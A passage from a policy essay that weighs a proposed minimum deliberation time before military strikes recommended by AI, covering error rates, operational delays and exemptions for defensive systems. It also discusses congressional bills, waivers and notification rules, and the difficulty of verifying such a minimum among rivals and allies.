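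Ellison seems to have needed only moments. He could see a face in front of him, and learned more from it than an analyst might from an hour of grey overhead video. We cannot tell from one story how often this happens, and there must be others in which a soldier hesitated and the gunman was an enemy.

Even a complete list of errors could mislead without a count of the strikes that were not mistaken. Suppose investigators find ten mistaken strikes that officers approved within a minute and ten that followed hours of watching. If the army carried out 5,000 quick strikes and 500 slow ones, the error rates were 0.2 per cent for quick strikes and 2 per cent for slow ones. If those totals were reversed, the quick strikes would have the higher error rate. Armies do not publish these totals. They also tend to watch longest when a target is doubtful, so the slow strikes would probably include more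 hard cases.

Some errors also go undiscovered. Three days after the Kabul strike, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it "righteous". The Pentagon admitted the mistake only after journalists had traced Ahmadi's movements and spoken to his family and colleagues. In a remote district with no reporters, the same strike might have been recorded as a success that followed eight hours of careful observation.

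A military could fill part of the gap by logging every recommendation that an officer rejected or postponed, with the reason and anything staff later learned about the target. The Senate committee's proposed repository of near misses could hold such cases. Many of these cases would remain uncertain, because an officer who lets a car drive away may never find out who was in it.

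## What would a delay cost in combat, and can exceptions contain the cost?

A pause before a strike can prevent a mistake, but it can also let a rocket launcher get away, and people may die as a result. Supporters of faster targeting also worry that a force that pauses before every strike might carry out fewer of them. A delay can cause one problem without the other. For example, a five-second wait could ruin a shot at an incoming missile but make almost no difference to how many buildings an air force can bomb in a day.

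### How many strikes a floor would allow

If reviewers handle one file at a time and spend exactly the minimum on each, this formula gives the most approvals a team can make:

approvals per hour = reviewers × 3,600 ÷ seconds per review

| Decision floor | One reviewer | Twenty reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 720 an hour | 14,400 an hour |
| 20 seconds | 180 an hour | 3,600 an hour |
| 60 seconds | 60 an hour | 1,200 an hour |
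| 300 seconds | 12 an hour | 240 an hour |

On the first day of the war with Iran, American forces struck about 1,000 targets, or 42 an hour. With a five-second minimum, the waits for all 1,000 would total 83 minutes. With a 60-second minimum, one reviewer on duty could still keep up. A five-minute minimum would require four reviewers on duty around the clock, or twelve people in three shifts. A force that can strike 1,000 targets in a day can probably spare twelve people, though officers with the authority to approve strikes are scarcer than analysts.

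ARI calls a five-second delay "operationally cheap", and for a planned campaign it is right. For the same reason, a five-second minimum would do little to slow a campaign that produces targets faster than staff can check them.

The hourly averages don't show the delay when many targets appear at once. If software flags 30 vehicles together, a lone officer under a one-minute floor would need half an hour to approve them all. A definition in Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), could help. It lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of one model. One wait could then cover the whole formation, provided the officer had time to check that no ambulance was driving among the tanks.

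### Targets that get away

Suppose a launcher is equally likely to drive off at any moment in the next ten minutes. A five-second delay would let it escape in about 0.8 per cent of cases, a one-minute delay in 10 per cent and a five-minute delay in half. Fewer launchers would escape if a drone could follow them, or if the officer could review the file during the several minutes an aircraft needed to arrive anyway.

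In the scenario on The Cove, the commander has ninety seconds to authorise a strike, and the legal officer has thirty of those seconds to give advice. A five-second minimum would hardly affect this commander, but a five-minute minimum would rule out the strike unless it was waived. The article also suggests that a second officer should approve the riskier strikes recommended by AI, and that each unit should limit the delay this adds. The unit would then need to decide what happens if the second officer has not answered in time. If the strike goes ahead anyway, it no longer needs the second officer's approval, and the officer can stop it only by objecting before the limit is reached.

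An escaped target is not always a loss. The essay in War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical commander who is responsible for scores of coalition deaths and is about to leave a compound for an unknown destination. A strike would be lawful, but he is in contact with a faction that is secretly exploring a ceasefire, and killing him would almost certainly end the talks. A tally of missed targets would count his escape as a harm caused by waiting, even if it had saved the talks.

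### Drones that lose contact

If a drone needs an operator's approval to strike, an enemy can disable it by jamming its link. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers this the strongest military case for autonomy. But nobody can recall an autonomous drone once its link is lost, so its mistakes are harder to stop.

Schiff's bill would let a drone that has lost contact continue to attack targets an operator had already selected, but not choose new ones. This is compatible with a minimum deliberation time, because an officer could spend an hour reviewing a bridge before the drone took off, and the drone could still attack the bridge after losing its link. The military would lose the chance to attack targets nobody knew about at launch, such as a rocket launcher hidden in a barn.

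Eric Wesley, a retired American general, and Aaron Poynton, who runs a defence company, describe a broader kind of advance approval in Small Wars Journal. In their example, a commander authorises a system to attack enemy armoured vehicles for one hour within set boundaries, with confidence thresholds and procedures for aborting. Schiff's wording may allow this too, because it bars attacks on classes of target only if no operator has selected them beforehand. The commander's judgement might hold for the full hour in an empty desert, but it could be out of date within minutes on a road that refugees are using.

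Senator Mark Kelly's U.S. Senate bill would require fail-safe mechanisms that permit manual control when an enemy jams or deceives a system, "when appropriate given system design". Manual control helps a ship's crew with a console on board, but operators can't use it on a distant drone without a working link.

Even a working link adds delay. ARI's post points out that American forces already cope with slow connections and buffered data, so a pause would not be entirely new to them. But it would add to the existing delay. If video takes two seconds to arrive and a command takes two seconds to return, a five-second minimum pause means the weapon fires at least nine seconds after the camera recorded the scene.

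### An enemy that fires first

ARI concedes that a five-second floor "will be a disadvantage" if China or Russia fields weapons that engage at machine speed. Suppose two opposing armoured vehicles detect each other at the same moment and each needs two seconds to aim. The vehicle without a floor fires after two seconds and may destroy the other, which cannot fire until seven seconds have passed.

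A planned attack on a warehouse involves no such race. A five-second minimum also would not prevent a force from matching an enemy's overall pace, since twenty reviewers could approve targets at more than 300 times the hourly rate of that first day in Iran.

Wesley and Poynton expect future battles to include swarms of cheap weapons that act faster than a chain of command can respond. If 100 drones attacked a ship, an officer who had to wait five seconds before shooting at each one would need more than eight minutes. But a minimum deliberation time is meant to protect people, and shooting down an uncrewed drone over open sea kills nobody. If the rule covered only attacks that could kill or injure someone, the ship could defend itself without waiting. This limit would also remove the disadvantage of delay in many fights between machines, though not in the duel between two crewed vehicles.

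War on the Rocks accepts that Western forces must match their adversaries' capabilities, but argues that restraint holds alliances together and sustains domestic support for a war. This is plausible for a campaign lasting months, though hard to measure. The argument does not help a crew who will be dead in three seconds unless they fire, so such cases need an exception.

### Could waiting kill more civilians?

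Wesley and Poynton argue that a rigid requirement for real-time approval could increase civilian deaths. An operator who has been awake for 18 hours and is under fire may have no time for an independent review, so the approval becomes a formality. The machine may also be better at identifying targets. They cite John Murray, another retired general, who recalled that the Army could consider tank gunners ready for battle once they correctly identified 80 per cent of the vehicles on a set of flash cards. Experimental algorithms had reached about 98.8 per cent on recognition tasks.

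This compares a pass mark for soldiers with a test result for software, and Wesley and Poynton do not say that both were tested on the same images. It also concerns vehicles, which are easier to recognise than a militant in civilian clothes.

The comparison has a more basic problem, because approval adds a person's check to the machine's instead of replacing it. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 12 are wrong. If an officer rejects 6 of the wrong ones and 50 of the valid ones, the force carries out 6 wrong strikes instead of 12 and loses 50 valid ones. Civilian deaths could still rise if some of those 50 targets were launchers that later shelled a town. Estimating whether deaths would rise requires knowing how dangerous the missed targets were, which the two accuracy figures do not measure.

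Civilians may also enter the area during the wait. Suppose a commander is waiting for a street to clear, and it stays clear for only twenty seconds. A one-minute minimum wait that started when the street cleared would make the commander miss the chance to strike. The commander should therefore complete the review beforehand, and a final look at the live video should not restart the clock.

Wesley and Poynton object to judging human control by who gives the final approval, and prefer to judge it by earlier decisions. They do not discuss a minimum time for those decisions, but one could apply when the commander sets a mission's area, targets and limits. They also want the strongest requirements for direct human review in populated areas and for systems that select human targets, where a longer minimum would be most useful.

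War on the Rocks proposes using AI to improve the review. Software could find relevant precedents, warn of trouble with allies and act as a "live red team" that challenges each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. This would give the officer something useful to read during the wait. Reading even a twenty-word objection takes about five seconds at four words a second, so considering it would take longer than ARI's minimum.

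The essay acknowledges that software can limit which options a commander sees. A second program might also share the first one's errors. If both had relied on the database that listed the school in Minab as a military building, the second would have had no basis for flagging the error. Testers could plant false targets to find out whether the second program catches mistakes that officers miss.

### Interceptors, guns and crewed aircraft

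A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 1.5 kilometres in five seconds, so some defensive systems cannot wait for a person. ARI and the main bills in Congress all include exceptions for these systems, but the exceptions differ in scope. The bills include the bipartisan *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, which Representative Don Beyer introduced in July (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Only ARI proposes a minimum deliberation time. The table shows how each exception would probably work if Congress added such a minimum to it.

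| Proposal | Interceptor firing at a shell or missile | Artillery firing at an enemy gun | Air defence firing at a crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARI | Exempt | Floor applies | Floor applies, unless Congress exempts the whole system |
| Schiff | Exempt if there is no time to approve each shot and no death or serious injury is foreseeable | Floor applies | Floor applies |
| Kelly | Exempt if human supervision remains part of the design | Floor probably applies | Possibly exempt, as an "incoming threat" |
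| Beyer | Exempt | Possibly exempt | Exempt if the weapon is part of a missile-defence system |

Beyer's exception covers systems designed to "engage missiles, munitions, or other weapons" that an enemy is using against American forces. A howitzer shelling an American base is such a weapon, so artillery that fires back might qualify, even though its fire would endanger the howitzer's crew and anyone living nearby. Schiff's test is better because the exemption doesn't apply when death or serious injury is reasonably foreseeable.

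His bill also has loopholes. It lists "unmanned aircraft systems" among the exempt defensive systems, which probably means systems that shoot drones down but could also include armed drones. The requirements that the situation be urgent and that no death be foreseeable would limit the harm from that broader reading. Another exemption covers systems whose "sole purpose and outcome" is to identify potential targets. If a court decided that this included parts of Maven, the bill's main safeguards would not apply to some of the software that makes hasty approval possible.

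A minimum deliberation time should apply to artillery that returns fire at an enemy gun, because radar can trace a shell back to the gun but cannot show whether civilians are sheltering beside it. If the gun fires six shells a minute, a five-second wait allows at most one more shell, while a one-minute wait allows about six. Staff could reduce the need for a long wait by reviewing the area in advance and marking places where return fire is forbidden.

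A short minimum delay also makes sense before strikes on crewed aircraft. In five seconds, the aircraft that the Vincennes shot down would have travelled only about half a nautical mile. If an approaching aircraft launches a missile, the ship's crew could intercept the missile immediately under the exemption for munitions.

Exemptions remain difficult because the software may decide which category a target belongs to. Patriot's software classified the British Tornado as a missile in 2003, so an exemption based on that label would have let the battery fire without waiting. Schiff's test might have prevented this, because testers already knew that the software misclassified aircraft, and a lawyer could argue that a death was foreseeable wherever allied aircraft were flying. The bill would also require an advance review to certify that local defence systems covering densely populated areas can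 distinguish military targets from civilians.

### Keeping waivers rare

Asking permission to skip a five-second wait will usually take a commander longer than waiting. Waivers from such a short minimum would therefore have to be granted in advance and cover many strikes, so they would probably become routine. With a ten-minute minimum, a one-minute call to a senior officer could save nine minutes, so the officer could consider each case separately. Short minimums are better suited to narrow exclusions, or to software that unlocks the approval button when radar shows an imminent impact.

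Two other Democratic bills set stricter conditions than ARI's "mission necessary" waiver. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI — sort of*, Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would require the defence secretary to show "extraordinary circumstances" before waiving its limits on autonomous weapons. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's would require both chambers to pass a resolution before the Pentagon used or fielded fully autonomous weapons. John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict prefers a vote to a waiver that depends only on the executive's own findings and reports. A vote is suitable for deciding whether to field a type of weapon, but Congress could not hold one in time for a strike planned for the same night.

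For urgent strikes, Congress would have to rely on being notified. ARI compares its proposed notice with existing rules on cyber operations, citing section 394 of Title 10, the part of American law that governs the armed forces. That section, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, is a weak model because it requires only a quarterly briefing to the defence committees, so they might learn of a waiver three months later.

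The neighbouring sections are stricter. Under section 395, in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the defence secretary must give the committees written notice of a sensitive military cyber operation within 48 hours. Section 396 sets the same deadline after the use of an approved cyber weapon. Section 130f, the U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for sensitive military operations*, also sets a 48-hour deadline and is not limited to cyberspace. According to U.S. Code notes, Congress added that section's deadline in 2016, before which the section required prompt notice without specifying a number of hours.

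Section 396 would be a better model for a waiver rule than section 395, which applies only when the United States is not in hostilities with the target country or group, or has not publicly acknowledged the hostilities. A waiver rule with that limit would not apply in an open war such as the one with Iran, when commanders would probably use most of their waivers. Section 396 has no such limit. Ali argues in *The Bloody Nose* that section 395 also leaves the oversight of some preparatory cyber operations unchanged. The Hoover Institution's *The Domestic Legal Framework* takes a more favourable view of the cyber rules as a whole and credits Congress's repeated, constructive involvement.

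Notice after a strike can discourage the next unnecessary waiver, though it comes too late for anyone hit by mistake. Separate notices for 300 strikes in a day would overwhelm the committees. It would be more useful if each waiver named an approving officer from outside the unit, gave a reason and expired after a few days, and if the Pentagon reported what share of strikes relied on waivers. A share of 2 per cent would suggest that waivers were exceptional, while 50 per cent would mean that either the minimum time was too long or commanders were evading it.

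The bills would require some of the necessary reporting. Beyer's would require a report within a year on how far its rules had "prevented or delayed" the use of force, which would help Congress measure how much the rules hamper operations. Schiff's would require a list every six months of systems that do not comply, with any justification for keeping them and a plan to fix or retire them. It would also allow, but not require, testers to examine whether operators have "enough time to exercise judgment". Officers may still ignore the rules if breaking them has no consequences. In comments to Responsible Statecraft, Roberto González, an anthropologist who studies military technology, asked what the point would be if violators received only a reprimand.

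### Would one country adopt a floor alone?

The United States already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" under Directive 3000.09, whatever China or Russia does. A country could likewise benefit from adopting a minimum deliberation time on its own if the mistakes it prevented mattered more than the opportunities it lost. That seems likely for planned strikes on buildings, where a short delay does little harm, and unlikely for a duel that the faster side wins.

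Wesley and Poynton write that "unilateral restraint is not arms control" and that international limits will matter only with verification, deterrence and consequences for cheating. This is a fair objection to a treaty meant to slow an enemy down. But a domestic minimum deliberation time is meant to reduce a country's own mistakes, and it could do that even if no rival adopted one.

Rivals would find it very hard to verify that both sides were observing an agreed minimum delay. Satellites can count missile silos but cannot detect a setting in targeting software, which an engineer could change from five seconds to zero after the inspectors left. The time of an explosion does not reveal when the recommendation appeared on a screen, so inspectors would need the approval logs, which would expose secret sensors and targets. Linking the log entries with hashes could show that nobody had altered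 them, but not that the system had recorded every strike.

Allies are in a better position because they often share software and intelligence. War on the Rocks urges allied governments to agree now on which judgements should stay human. Their standards currently differ. According to The Cove, Britain calls for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", neither of which specifies a deliberation time.

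If only some allies had a minimum wait, a headquarters could avoid delay by sending its targets to the country with the shortest one. Coalition rules would therefore need to apply the longest minimum among the participants, whichever country's aircraft dropped the bomb. A supplier could build a shared minimum into the software, and each ally could inspect the logs of joint operations.
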